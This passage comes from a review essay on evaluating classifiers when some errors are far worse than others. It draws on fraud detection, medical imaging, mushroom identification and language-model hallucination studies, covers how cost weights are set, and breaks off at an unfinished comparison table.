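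Each row is an average of only three simulated runs, and the gaps in the last column are small. Under a simpler rule that only sends alerts to analysts, the detector with everything again lost the least, at 40.4% compared with 44.5% and 47.4%. The simulation is good evidence that this reversal can happen, but it isn't good evidence of how often it happens in real banks.

Fraud losses alone can be just as misleading. With a deliberately degraded detector (AUC 0.70), the same blocking rule cut losses from 78% of the stolen value to 55%, but it also blocked about 423,000 genuine transfers. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that each wrongful block costs 50 reais plus 2% of the amount, which brought the total cost to 7.8 times the money at stake.

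### Setting a limit on false alarms

Many teams avoid assigning a monetary cost to errors. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* describes the cost structure of a fraud detection system as complex, "if not impossible, to determine". A common alternative is to fix the false-positive rate and compare detectors on recall, the share of frauds they catch.

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure for the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six artificial datasets modelled on real applications to open a bank account. Each contains a million applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. The score is recall at a 5% false-positive rate. Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at a fraud-detection company, explain that clients typically set such a limit because a wrongly flagged customer may go to another bank.

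A 5% limit allows about 49,500 false alarms per million applications. A detector with 50% recall would catch about 5,000 frauds, so the bank would turn away ten honest applicants for each fraudster. *FiFAR* (2023), a later dataset based on the same data, points out that fixing the rate implicitly sets a relationship between the two error costs. A fixed rate also treats all false alarms alike, although a refusal matters far more to someone who has no other account. In the tests by Jesus and colleagues, the best-performing models flagged honest applicants over 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones.

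*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) uses a much tighter limit of 0.15%. Its final model caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds and wrongly flagged 190 genuine payments, or one for every six frauds caught. Blocking flagged payments therefore saves money only if a wrongful refusal costs less than six missed frauds. The paper also uses a cost function that gives a wrongful refusal a weight of 13, on the grounds that losing a customer costs much more than a single theft. At that weight, letting every payment through would have been cheaper. The paper acknowledges that the limit and the cost function describe different ways of operating the system. But the 28% recall alone doesn't show whether the model saves money, because that depends on the cost assigned to a wrongful refusal.

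### How many alerts can the staff review?

Investigators can call only a limited number of cardholders each day. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* therefore recommends measuring the share of frauds among the k most suspicious payments, where k is the number the team can check each day.

This measure is useful for investigators, but it doesn't account for payment amounts. Suppose the bank in the earlier example can check only two payments. Ranking by probability selects the payments of €20 and €15, while ranking by expected loss selects those of €3,000 and €2,000. Each pair contains one fraud, so both have a precision of 50%, but checking the first pair saves €20 and checking the second saves €3,000. When every alert costs the same to investigate, a limited team saves the most money on average by checking the payments with the largest expected losses.

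The best detector can also change with the size of the team. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of models built by AI coding agents, gives an example with a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, where a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $100.

| Cases reviewed per month | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by model with AUC 0.770 | 562 | 1,351 | 3,714 |
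| Caught by model with AUC 0.747 | 603 | 1,287 | 3,462 |
| Approximate advantage of the first model | −$4,500 | $7,000 | $27,700 |

A team that can review only 5,000 cases should choose the model with the lower AUC. The paper calls the example illustrative because both models were selected and scored on the same data.

If a team doesn't know its exact capacity, it can average over a plausible range. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of money laundering at an insurer, takes a weighted average of the shares of laundering cases found in the top 2%, 4% and 6% of the list, with half the weight on 4%. The insurer wouldn't disclose its capacity but considered that range realistic.

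Analyst capacity also affects what an alert is worth. Turney notes that an alarm is useless without enough time to respond. Under Pix, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the transfer then goes through if no analyst has reviewed it. When Zeimarani and colleagues cut the team from six analysts to three, with the same detector and thresholds, the share of alerts that expired rose from about 2% to 77%, and losses rose from 12% to 32% of the stolen value. Matching shifts to the busiest hours cut expired alerts from 52% to 2% without any extra working time. A confusion matrix based on the detector's answers would count a fraud as caught even if its alert expired and the transfer went through.

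### Late reports, missing answers and adaptive thieves

All these measures assume that the bank knows which payments were fraudulent. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) notes that investigators check alerts quickly, but labels for the vast majority of payments arrive only days later, after customers have had time to report a theft. Pix customers have 80 days to contest a transfer. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) observes that some customers rarely check their statements, which is partly why some frauds are never discovered.

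Late reports make a detector look better than it is. Say it catches 60 of 100 frauds, and customers have reported only 20 of the 40 misses by the time of the test. Its recall then appears to be 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%, and its estimated savings are too high. Waiting for the remaining reports fixes this, but the result then reflects how thieves operated several months ago.

Blocked payments cause the opposite problem, because a bank that refuses a payment may never learn whether it was genuine, and so can't count its false alarms. Jesus and colleagues call this selective labelling. It affected their data only slightly, because the bank had screened out few applicants beforehand. Zeimarani and colleagues avoid it by using a simulator, which records whether each payment is fraudulent. A real bank could let through a small random sample of suspicious payments to see which were genuine,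 but it would have to accept some thefts, and large payments might be too expensive to include.

Thieves also change their methods once a detector starts to catch them. Jesus and colleagues imitated this in one dataset by adding features that help identify fraud in the first six months but not in the last two. Performance fell markedly, and the models that did best on the unchanged data did not necessarily do best on this dataset.

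Thieves can adapt to a threshold based on amounts by making smaller payments. At a 5% probability of fraud, Detector H flags only payments above €200, so a thief who worked this out could avoid an alert by splitting the €3,000 theft into 16 payments of €187.50. The number of payments might raise suspicion, but only if the detector considers them together. A bank should therefore calculate the potential loss from the whole series of linked payments, and test its detector on deliberately split thefts.

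### When a confusion pair contains both trivial and ruinous errors

In the public card dataset that Höppner and colleagues used, a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10 and another third were for more than €99.99. Missing any of them counts as the same confusion pair, "fraud called genuine", but an investigation would cost more than many of the thefts. A tiny charge may be a thief testing a stolen card, so the amount can understate the harm. Missing a few large frauds can still lose more money than missing many small ones, and the confusion rate doesn't show this difference.

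Few other fields can read the cost of an error off a bank statement. In May 2026, Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, proposed estimating it from how much human annotators disagree. If several people judge whether a comment is toxic, the cost of misclassifying it is the size of

log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

With natural logarithms, a comment with a 10–0 vote has a cost of about 2.40, one with a 6–4 vote about 0.34, and one with a 5–5 vote zero. The normalised excess cost is the total cost of the misclassified cases divided by the total cost of all cases, so it equals the error rate if every case has the same cost.

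On 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalised excess cost of 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments the annotators had disagreed about. The gap was smaller for photographs of injured turkeys (6.7% and 4.2%). For predicting high blood pressure, where the cost was the distance from the diagnostic threshold, the figures were 21.7% and 14.8%.

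The new score ranked methods almost the same way as the error rate did, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98. Weighting training examples by cost didn't reliably help either. It improved the score for turkeys from 4.2% to 3.6% but worsened it for plant photographs from 10.4% to 11.1%. So the new score is mainly useful for describing a model's errors better, and doesn't help much in choosing a model.

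Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that the method assumes clear cases matter more. Annotators may agree because they share a bias, and developers could dismiss errors as "ambiguous" when they mainly affect groups with few annotators. Replacing the annotators with a language model looks risky too. The model's confidence ratings correlated with the human-derived error weights at only 0.09 for comments and 0.25 for turkeys.

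A more basic objection for catastrophic confusions is that agreement measures how clear a case is, not how much harm an error would do. Ten experts might agree equally firmly about a death cap and a supermarket mushroom. If they split 5–5 on whether a mushroom is poisonous, the formula assigns no penalty to calling it edible, even though a forager should leave such a mushroom alone. In Kang and Mussmann's datasets, the rarer class, such as toxic comments, also tended to have lower penalties, so the score can give less weight to the cases that a safety evaluator cares about most. Kang and Mussmann allow penalties from other sources to replace or supplement the votes, and an evaluator would need to use that option for dangerous errors.

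## Do aggregate scores hide safety-critical failures?

An average can make a dangerous model look safe in three ways. The dangerous class may be too rare to affect the score much. The model may do well on a class as a whole but badly on one kind of case within it. Or the score may count severe and mild errors alike. Researchers have documented all three problems. Accuracy is still useful, because a model with much higher accuracy usually makes fewer errors of every kind, including severe ones. It is least reliable for comparing models with nearly the same score.

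Rarity is the easiest problem to fix, because reporting sensitivity can expose failures that accuracy hides. On the final test of the 2024 skin-lesion contest, a system that called every lesion benign would have had 99.9% accuracy but zero sensitivity. But sensitivity is also an average, taken over all the cases in the dangerous class, so it can hide failures too.

### When a class looks healthy but part of it fails

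Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a class contains distinct kinds of cases that nobody has labelled separately, and a model may do much worse on some of them.

Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A radiologist looked through the errors of a well-known type of chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not:

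| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment and are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall score therefore mostly reflects how well the model finds patients whom a doctor has already found. (The three AUCs don't quite fit together. If they all used the same comparison images, the overall figure should be about 0.91. But the gap between the two groups is much larger than this discrepancy.)

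A hip-fracture model had a similar weakness despite an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the subtle ones. These rates imply about 12 missed fractures, about seven of them in the neck of the bone, although such fractures made up only 13% of the total. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would expect the model to miss about one fracture in 50, but it missed about one in ten of the subtle ones.

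Poor performance on a subgroup is not always dangerous. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, a third model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this matters much to patients, because joint wear is rarely urgent. The dataset's labels also missed 40% of the worn joints, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been correct answers.

Finding a subgroup that nobody has labelled is harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three approaches: listing and labelling the important subgroups in advance, having a radiologist look for patterns in the errors, and using a program to group similar images. The program worked for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error group and 84% of those in a low-error group. It did not help find the arm X-rays with metal implants, which made up 29% of one group and 26%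 of the other.

A model that performs equally well across age and sex groups can still have hidden failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that breaking results down by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, misses failures that depend on properties of the image signal, which clinical records don't include. Automatic grouping may miss them too, because it usually relies on the network's internal representation of each image, and training encourages the network to ignore this kind of variation. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that important failures don't always correspond to the attributes developers have recorded.

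### Which patients do chest X-ray models miss?

Breakdowns by age and sex can still reveal a lot. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public chest X-ray collections, separately and combined, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models' average AUCs, 0.81 to 0.86, were at or near the best of the time. The researchers then measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model labelled "no finding".

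Only the collection from a Boston hospital recorded race and insurance. In that collection, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

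The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the model leaned towards calling these patients healthy, as it would if its threshold were too high for them. If it had simply been less accurate for them, both kinds of error should have risen. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used one threshold for everyone, chosen to maximise F1. Separate thresholds could equalise the miss rates, but they would raise false alarms in the affected groups and require the hospital to know each patient's group. They would also be hard to estimate for small groups.

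Which group seems worse off depends on the denominator. Among patients whom the model called healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women and younger people, because fewer young patients are ill. A 15-year-old with a "no finding" result is therefore less likely to be ill than an 85-year-old with the same result, even though the model is more likely to miss illness in a 15-year-old who has it. For a hospital that uses the model to decide who sees a doctor first, the miss rate matters more, because it measures how many of the ill patients the model calls healthy.

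The pattern didn't hold in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the test included very few patients over 80. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, so they may repeat the doctors' oversights.

These gaps persist in a newer kind of model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 images, it matched or beat three radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. Yet its miss rates differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. On a Spanish dataset, the miss rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest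 gap, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, but only 102 images showed them. Some of the biggest gaps are probably partly due to chance.

### A safety score that concealed missed cancers

Scores designed to count only dangerous errors can have the same problem. The correction method that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates published in May 2026 reduced confusions between benign and malignant cases, but separating the two directions gives a less encouraging picture for skin lesions:

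| Error | Skin, before | Skin, after | Prostate, before | Prostate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant called benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| Benign called malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Total | 220 | 145 | 191 | 167 |

On skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the system missed three more cancers than before. The study's main safety score still rose by five percentage points. If a missed cancer is more than 26 times as harmful as a false alarm, the method increased the total harm. Three extra misses could easily be chance, so this isn't good evidence that the method makes a skin-lesion system more dangerous. But it also gives no reason to think that the method would help such a system catch more cancers. On prostate tissue, the method reduced misses, the more dangerous error, by 15%.

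Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also interpret a small rise in mild errors as a good sign, because the system might now mistake one cancer for another instead of calling it benign. The skin-lesion figures don't fit this explanation, since confusions between two cancers fell from 30 to 27 while confusions between two benign lesions rose from 64 to 78.

### Do more accurate models make milder mistakes?

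The best evidence for accuracy comes from ImageNet, where researchers have compared hundreds of models on the same photographs. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller et al., 2019) measured how far apart the right and wrong answers were in a tree of categories, where two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a lamppost are far apart. Newer networks had much lower error rates than older ones, but the mix of mild and severe mistakes hardly changed, so severe mistakes became rarer too.

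If overall error falls while the mix of mild and severe mistakes stays the same, severe mistakes fall as fast as mild ones. For example, if a tenth of all mistakes are severe, a model that cuts its error rate from 40% to 20% also cuts severe errors from 4% to 2%. Bertinetto and colleagues present the unchanged mix as a failing of the field, and in one sense it is. But they also recall that the organisers of the ImageNet contest once scored entries by distance in the class hierarchy, and stopped because this ranked them in the same order as ordinary error.

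Efforts to make mistakes milder ran into a different problem:

| Training method | Images misclassified | Average severity per mistake | Average severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Earlier method that uses the tree | 41.5% | 6.69 | 2.78 |
| New method, set to favor milder mistakes | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |

Both alternatives made the average mistake milder and the overall result worse. This can happen because, as *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) explains, some methods add many mild mistakes while making about as many severe ones as before, which lowers the average severity without preventing any severe ones. Average severity can therefore be as misleading as accuracy. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) instead plots the number of mistakes at each level of severity,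 which makes the problem easy to spot.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had people judge severity. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes of one strong model and found that only 378 were real. In the rest, the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the original label was at fault. The panel called a mistake major if someone who knew the class definitions would find it obviously wrong. It then reviewed a second, slightly more accurate model. The published percentages imply these counts:

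| Errors | First model | More accurate model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | about 154 | about 89 | −42% |
| Minor | about 224 | about 160 | −29% |
| Total | 378 | 249 | −34% |

Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first. This is a fair reading, since the difference between the two models' shares of major errors could be due to chance. But there is also no sign in the counts that stronger models fix major errors later than other errors.

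The more accurate model corrected 209 of the first model's mistakes but made 170 apparent new ones, of which at least 78 were real. A developer who replaces a model with a more accurate one therefore can't assume that it will still get right every case the old one did. Most pairs of confused classes appeared only once or twice, so even this careful review couldn't measure how often a particular confusion happens.

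*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) automated the review and applied it to 962 models. The program checks each error for a mitigating explanation, such as a close resemblance between two classes or an object that often appears alongside the predicted one. It counts errors with no such explanation as severe failures. As accuracy rose, severe failures made up a smaller share of errors, so they declined faster than errors overall. For photographs of man-made objects, the share fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed 93%, counting any valid label as correct. The sample is much larger than the panel's two models, and the results suggest that accuracy understates progress.

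The program sometimes disagreed with the experts. On the first model the panel had reviewed, it counted as severe 16% of the errors the experts could explain, and it agreed with their explanation for 73% of the rest. A bigger problem for safety is that catastrophic confusions often involve look-alikes, and Peychev and colleagues treat confusing similar classes as a minor error. Such confusions made up up to 88% of the errors on living things. Grading errors by a tree of species has the same drawback. The death cap and the grisette belong to the same genus, so mistaking one for the other would count as one of the mildest errors possible. The ImageNet studies are good evidence that absurd mistakes become rarer as models improve, but much weaker evidence about dangerous ones.

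### Why accuracy is a weak guide between similar models

A much more accurate model can make fewer severe errors than a weaker one, even if a larger share of its errors are severe. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases makes severe errors in at most 1%, even if all its errors are severe. If another model is wrong in 20% of cases and a tenth of its errors are severe, it makes severe errors in 2%, so the first model is safer on this test.

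When two models have similar overall accuracy, the more accurate one can still make more severe errors. Say one model is wrong in 5.0% of cases and another in 4.8%. If 10% of the first model's errors are severe and 15% of the second's are, the second makes severe errors in 0.72% of cases, over 40% more often than the first model's 0.50%.

Two models can differ this much even if they are equally good at telling cases apart. In the earlier mushroom example, Model A missed 100 poisonous mushrooms and raised 50 false alarms. With a slightly more cautious threshold, it might miss 50 and raise 100 false alarms. Its accuracy would still be 98.5%, but it would make half as many dangerous errors. Developers of strong models choose different thresholds, which probably helps explain why one FungiCLEF team named more species correctly than another but had almost six times the poison cost.

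Language models with similar error rates can also differ in how severe their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). Many of the questions were traps, and most models got more than half of them wrong. Wang then compared pairs of models whose error rates were within five percentage points of each other. In 58 of these pairs, one model gave significantly more answers scored 3 or above, even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

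Wang's headline result is less convincing. It relies on a slope, borrowed from earthquake research, that describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes, or 31 when only AI judges scored the answers. But the slope depends heavily on which errors are included. When Wang used the same minimum severity for every model, the number of such pairs ranged from 38 to two and was lowest at the highest minimum. The relationship between slope and model size also changed direction depending on the minimum. The plain count of severe answers is easier to trust, although the AI judges agreed with each other only moderately well.

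Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from models' errors on easy ones. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.44, below the target of 0.75 set in advance, and the predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model makes severe errors will probably have to test it on cases where such errors can occur.

In medicine, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, scored AI advice on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. They conclude that accuracy benchmarks can't replace direct measurement of harm. The wide range alone doesn't prove this, since the systems with the fewest severe errors could also have the best exam scores.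 Their stronger evidence is that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. A multiple-choice exam can easily miss this weakness because it lists the options for the model.

### How to tell whether severe errors fall as fast as ordinary ones

Settling the question requires counts of severe errors and of all errors for many models on the same test, from weak models to the best available. Researchers could plot one count against the other on logarithmic scales and measure the slope of the line:

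- A slope of 1 means that severe errors fall as fast as errors in general.
- A slope above 1 means that they fall faster, so accuracy understates progress on safety.
- A slope below 1 means that they fall more slowly, so accuracy overstates it.

The unchanged mix that Bertinetto and colleagues found corresponds to a slope of about 1. The panel's two models give a slope of about 1.3, but two models are far too few to rely on. Neither study measured harm.

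Evaluators should decide which confusions count as severe before they see any results, and should count "poisonous called edible" separately from the reverse. They should compare models at the same false-alarm rate, or a more cautious threshold will look like greater ability. They should also report results for known subgroups separately, because the slope could be 1 for pneumothorax as a whole and much lower for patients without a drain. Where possible, they should count actual harm, since in the Swedish mammography trial sensitivity clearly rose with AI but interval cancers didn't clearly fall.

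Researchers could run a few dozen models of different ages on FungiTastic's mushroom photographs and count how often each one calls a poisonous species edible. If the slope of these dangerous errors against total errors were 0.5 on a log-log plot, a model with a tenth of an older model's total errors would still make almost a third as many dangerous errors.

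## How should dangerous errors be weighted, and who sets the weights?

To count severe errors separately, an evaluator must decide which errors are severe. A weighted score also requires a number for how much worse they are than ordinary errors. Evaluators have based this number on monetary costs, health outcomes, expert judgement, the thresholds practitioners use and surveys of the people at risk. Numbers from these sources can differ by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to change which model scores best.

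### What does a missed danger cost?

Official cost figures often combine financial losses with harm to health. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, adds economic losses such as medical bills and lost productivity to a value for lost quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2011) values each injury as a fraction of the value of preventing a death: 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. The department's page (2021, since updated) puts the value of preventing a death at $14.2 million in 2025.

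These figures allow a rough estimate for mushrooms. About 0.22% of the people with symptoms who contacted French poison centres in the 2024 season died. Multiplying that share by $14.2 million gives about $31,000 per poisoning, without counting non-fatal illness. If a wasted meal costs $10, calling a poisonous mushroom edible is about 3,100 times as bad as calling an edible one poisonous. The estimate assumes that the user eats the mushroom and falls ill, so the true ratio could be much lower. Still, the estimate is far above the ratios used by FungiCLEF (100 to 1) and SnakeCLEF (5 to 2).

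If calling a poisonous mushroom edible is weighted 3,100 times as heavily as the opposite error, an app should call a mushroom edible only when the chance that it is poisonous is below about 0.03%. Few photographs could justify that much confidence, so the best advice would nearly always be "don't eat it". Hartnett and colleagues describe this effect more generally. As the weight on one error grows without limit, a classifier that minimises expected loss ends up always giving the cautious answer.

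Without outcome data, experts can at least rank the errors. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, did this for the vision systems of self-driving cars, where "background" means that the system sees no object:

| True object | Called pedestrian | Called vehicle | Called background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
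| Background | + | + | correct |

Missing a pedestrian gets the highest penalty, four plus signs, because pedestrians have no protection in a crash. The plus signs rank the errors but don't specify how much worse one is than another. Suppose one system misses one pedestrian, and another detects five pedestrians who aren't there. If each plus sign is worth one point, the penalties are 4 and 5, and the system that missed the pedestrian ranks higher. If each extra plus sign multiplies the penalty by ten, the penalties are 1,000 and 5, and the ranking reverses. The single plus sign for an imaginary pedestrian may also be too low, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash.

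In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) assigned numerical weights instead. Straying more than three metres from the direct route had a weight of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle 5, and a collision 25. Ferzana calls these ratios a reasonable engineering judgement and also tried milder weights of 1, 2 and 5. A simple model trained with the milder weights caught 96.0% of the severe events, compared with 98.5% for the original weights and 85.1% for training that ignored severity. This suggests that the exact weights don't matter much. But the robot never collided with anything in the main simulation, so the experiment could not test whether 25 was the right weight for a collision.

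### Finding the ratio behind a decision

As with the tamoxifen thresholds, if a practitioner would act at a cancer probability of p, one missed cancer counts as much as (1 − p) / p false alarms. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or ordering further tests. A missed cancer counts as much as about 19 unnecessary referrals at 5% and 2.33 at 30%, so its weight varies about eightfold across the plausible range. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds.

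Thresholds are less useful for weighting catastrophic errors. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. Few people could say which of these thresholds they use. A doctor's threshold may also depend on how many biopsies the hospital can manage, which is unrelated to the harm of a missed cancer.

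Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, suggest asking directly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. For predicting bankruptcy, they cite one estimate of about 35 and another of 10 to 50. If people can't answer, they can rank a few imaginary models instead. Suppose that 5 in 100 cases are dangerous:

- Someone prefers a model that catches every danger but wrongly flags 60% of harmless cases to one that flags nothing. They accept 57 false alarms to avoid five misses, so a miss must be at least 11.4 times as bad.
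- The same person prefers a model that gets 60% of each class wrong to one that flags everything. They accept three misses to avoid 38 false alarms, so a miss can be at most 12.7 times as bad.

The range of 11.4 to 12.7 is narrow mostly because we chose an error rate of 60% for the imaginary models. If they were wrong 50% of the time, the same preferences would give a range of 9.5 to 19. At 75%, the two preferences would contradict each other. Evaluators should repeat the exercise with several error rates before they trust the result.

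### Patients accept far more false alarms than professionals

The people at risk may weigh errors differently from the experts. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a scan for bowel cancer. One version found one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened but raised more false alarms. The median patient accepted up to 4,250 extra false alarms to find that cancer, compared with 1,250 for the median professional. The typical patient would therefore want a new AI system that raised 2,000 extra false alarms for each additional cancer it found, but the typical professional wouldn't.

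The patients' figure may be too low, because 4,250 was the highest number offered and 38% of patients refused to give up the better detection at any level. It may also be too high, because the trade-off is hard to grasp. The researchers told participants that each false alarm leads to a colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in about one in 500 people. At that rate, 4,250 false alarms would cause eight or nine perforations for each cancer found. About a third of the participants who first refused to trade changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed the harms.

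Ratios from one disease can't simply be applied to another. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 women would accept about 205 false alarms to avoid one death. Avoiding a death should be worth more than finding a cancer, yet 205 is only a twentieth of the bowel patients' figure. This may be partly because the women were told that about 3% of false alarms lead to unnecessary surgery. The two surveys also offered very different choices. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* warns that answers to such surveys can depend on the numbers people see and may not match what they would actually do.

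Many people don't seem to weigh the two errors at all. Dennison, Wright and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people in the UK for *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (2026). About two-thirds belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it brought only harms, and about a quarter traded benefits against harms. Members of the public who helped to design the survey had recommended leaving the harms out, but the researchers kept them in. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women also wanted the AI to be highly sensitive, even after interviewers explained that this would worry more healthy women.

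It is probably best to split the work. Experts should estimate what happens after each error, such as how many colonoscopies and perforations follow a false alarm. People who would bear the consequences should then see these estimates as plain counts and decide how bad the outcomes are. The organisers should publish the resulting range of weights before anyone submits a model, and developers should have no say in the weights for their own product.

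### Are the costs too subjective?

The objection that accuracy is neutral, while costs are a matter of opinion, has some merit. Dyrland and colleagues show that an evaluator who is equally uncertain about the values of both classes should average over the possible values, and that this average gives the same ranking as accuracy. So accuracy is a sensible choice for someone who has no idea which error is worse.

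But nobody is in that position with death caps. An evaluator who thinks a poisoning is somewhere between 100 and 3,000 times as bad as a wasted meal should average over that range, which is far from equal costs. Lombardo and colleagues propose a score that averages over such a range. When the range is narrow, using only its midpoint gives almost the same result.

Error weights derived from data still depend on opinion. Kang and Mussmann, who derive weights from disagreement between annotators, advise checking whether low agreement is concentrated in a particular social group, which could indicate bias. Publishing the full confusion matrix is a better safeguard against bad weights, because anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the score.

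### How often does a wrong cost matrix pick the wrong model?

Dyrland and colleagues compared the damage from wrong costs with the damage from standard scores. Their simulation, for problems with two classes, repeated these steps a million times:

1. Draw a "true" value for each of the four outcomes at random, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
2. Add a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.1 to each value, to imitate an evaluator who gets them somewhat wrong.
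3. Draw two classifiers at random and test them on the same mix of classes.
4. Check whether the mistaken values, or a standard score, put the two classifiers in the wrong order.

The mistaken values reversed the order in 4% of pairs, while accuracy reversed it in 8.7%. Accuracy was the best of the standard scores compared, including F1 and precision.

The result depends on what counts as a typical problem. Each simulated classifier got between 50% and 100% of each class right, with a median of 85%. All class balances were equally likely, as were all allowed combinations of true values. Under these assumptions, one error is at least ten times as bad as the other in about 13% of problems, and at least 100 times as bad in about 1.3%. We can therefore learn very little about catastrophic confusions from the 4% average.

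With extreme costs, even an error smaller than 0.1 can change the ranking. At 100 to 1, a false alarm costs 0.01 on this scale, so an evaluator who overestimates it by 0.07 turns the ratio into 12.5 to 1. Here are two invented models tested on 500 poisonous and 9,500 edible mushrooms:

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous called edible | 10 | 30 |
| Edible called poisonous | 500 | 100 |
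| Total cost at the true 100 to 1 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| Total cost at the mistaken 12.5 to 1 | 625 | 475 |

The mistaken ratio favors Model K, which makes the dangerous error three times as often. Evaluators can reduce this risk by estimating the ratio directly instead of placing each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are wrong by at most a factor of two, they will use a ratio between 50 and 200, and Model J wins throughout that range. The ranking of two models is in doubt only if it changes within that range.

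Using one average cost for a confusion pair can also be unreliable when a few errors of that type cost far more than the rest. Lombardo and colleagues simulated a company that predicts which customers will leave, where losing a large customer costs far more than losing a small one. Using one average cost for every lost customer ranked classifiers well in most settings, but became unreliable when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. "Poisonous called edible" may be such a pair, which is another reason to score the deadliest species separately.

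### Should 100 wasted meals offset one poisoning?

Even with the right costs, evaluators have to decide how to use them. There are four main options:

- A weighted sum adds up the cost of every error.
- A ceiling sets a maximum rate for each named confusion pair, and accuracy counts only for models that stay below every ceiling.
- A worst-case average takes the mean cost of the most costly cases, such as the worst 1%. Finance calls this expected shortfall.
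- Separate reporting gives the rate for each pair and no total.

These options can give very different pictures of the same three invented models, again tested on 500 poisonous and 9,500 edible mushrooms:

| | Model L | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
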